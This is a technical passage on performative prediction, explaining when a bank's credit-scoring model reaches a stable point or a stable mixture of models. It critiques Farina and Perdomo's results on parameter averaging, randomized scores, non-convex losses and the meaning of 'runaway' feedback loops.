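When ρ is at most 1, the bank can replace the mixture with one model, the average of the mixture's parameters, which is stable up to the same δ. Averaging the parameters changes the data by a limited amount, which the curvature of the loss offsets. This requires the mixture to pass a slightly stricter test, in which S(θ)·(θ − φ) replaces the difference in loss. The elimination method produces such mixtures if each deployment collects about 1/δ² data points, even for a strongly convex loss.

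This method also works at ρ = 1, where it is the first shown to find a stable model from finite samples. When ρ is just below 1, it avoids the hundreds of retrainings that plain retraining can take to converge. The average model's parameters may still be far from those of the stable point, because near the threshold quite different models can each be almost the best fit to their own data.

Above the threshold, averaging can fail completely. In the guessing example, the average of the two guesses is about 0.485. Deploying that average alone always produces an outcome of 1, so refitting returns 1 rather than 0.485.

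### Whether a stable mixture is stable enough

Stability is appealing because a stable model gives the bank no reason to retrain, but a mixture only partly removes that reason. In the guessing example, the best single guess for the mixture's data is about ½, and switching to it would seem to lower the loss slightly. But a bank that deployed ½ alone would see only outcomes of 0 and would start moving again. The mixture keeps the loop steady only as long as the bank keeps drawing from it. The gap in loss can't shrink to zero in this example, because some single guess always does at least slightly better than the mixture.

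Randomizing may also give two identical applicants different scores, such as 0.47 and 0.5. The difference hardly matters if the bank uses the scores to set an interest rate. But if it approves loans at a cut-off between those scores, one applicant gets a loan and the other does not, and the bank would have to explain that a random draw decided it.

The definition also assumes that people respond to the particular model used on them. This is reasonable for the students Farina and Perdomo describe, who respond to the prediction they receive. But a borrower who closes credit lines before applying doesn't know which model the bank will draw, so they can respond only to the mixture as a whole. The data will then differ from what the bank saw when it deployed each model separately, and the guarantee no longer applies.

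The loss must still be convex. Farina and Perdomo give a counterexample with the loss 1 − (z − θ)², where deploying θ produces the data point z = θ. The loss is highest when the model matches the data, and for every mixture of models, some single model has a loss at least ¼ lower on the data the mixture produces. The result therefore gives no guarantee for neural networks trained in the usual way, because their losses are not convex.

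Farina and Perdomo conclude that common algorithms such as gradient descent prevent runaway feedback loops, but this is true only in their sense of "runaway". In the earlier loop where the outcome is 1 + 2θ and θ cannot exceed 10, gradient steps from 0 climb to 10 and stay there. This counts as stable by their definition, but most people would call it a runaway loop because θ stops growing only when it reaches its limit.

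A stable mixture can have a high or low loss. In the example from Miller and colleagues, with outcome 0.8θ and loss −θz + ½θ², retraining settles on 0, the worst model in the range from −1 to 1. A mixture that picks −1 or 1 with equal probability has a loss of −0.3, the lowest that any model can achieve. This mixture is also stable, because no single model has a loss below 0 on the data the mixture produces. Gradient steps from any starting point still lead to 0.
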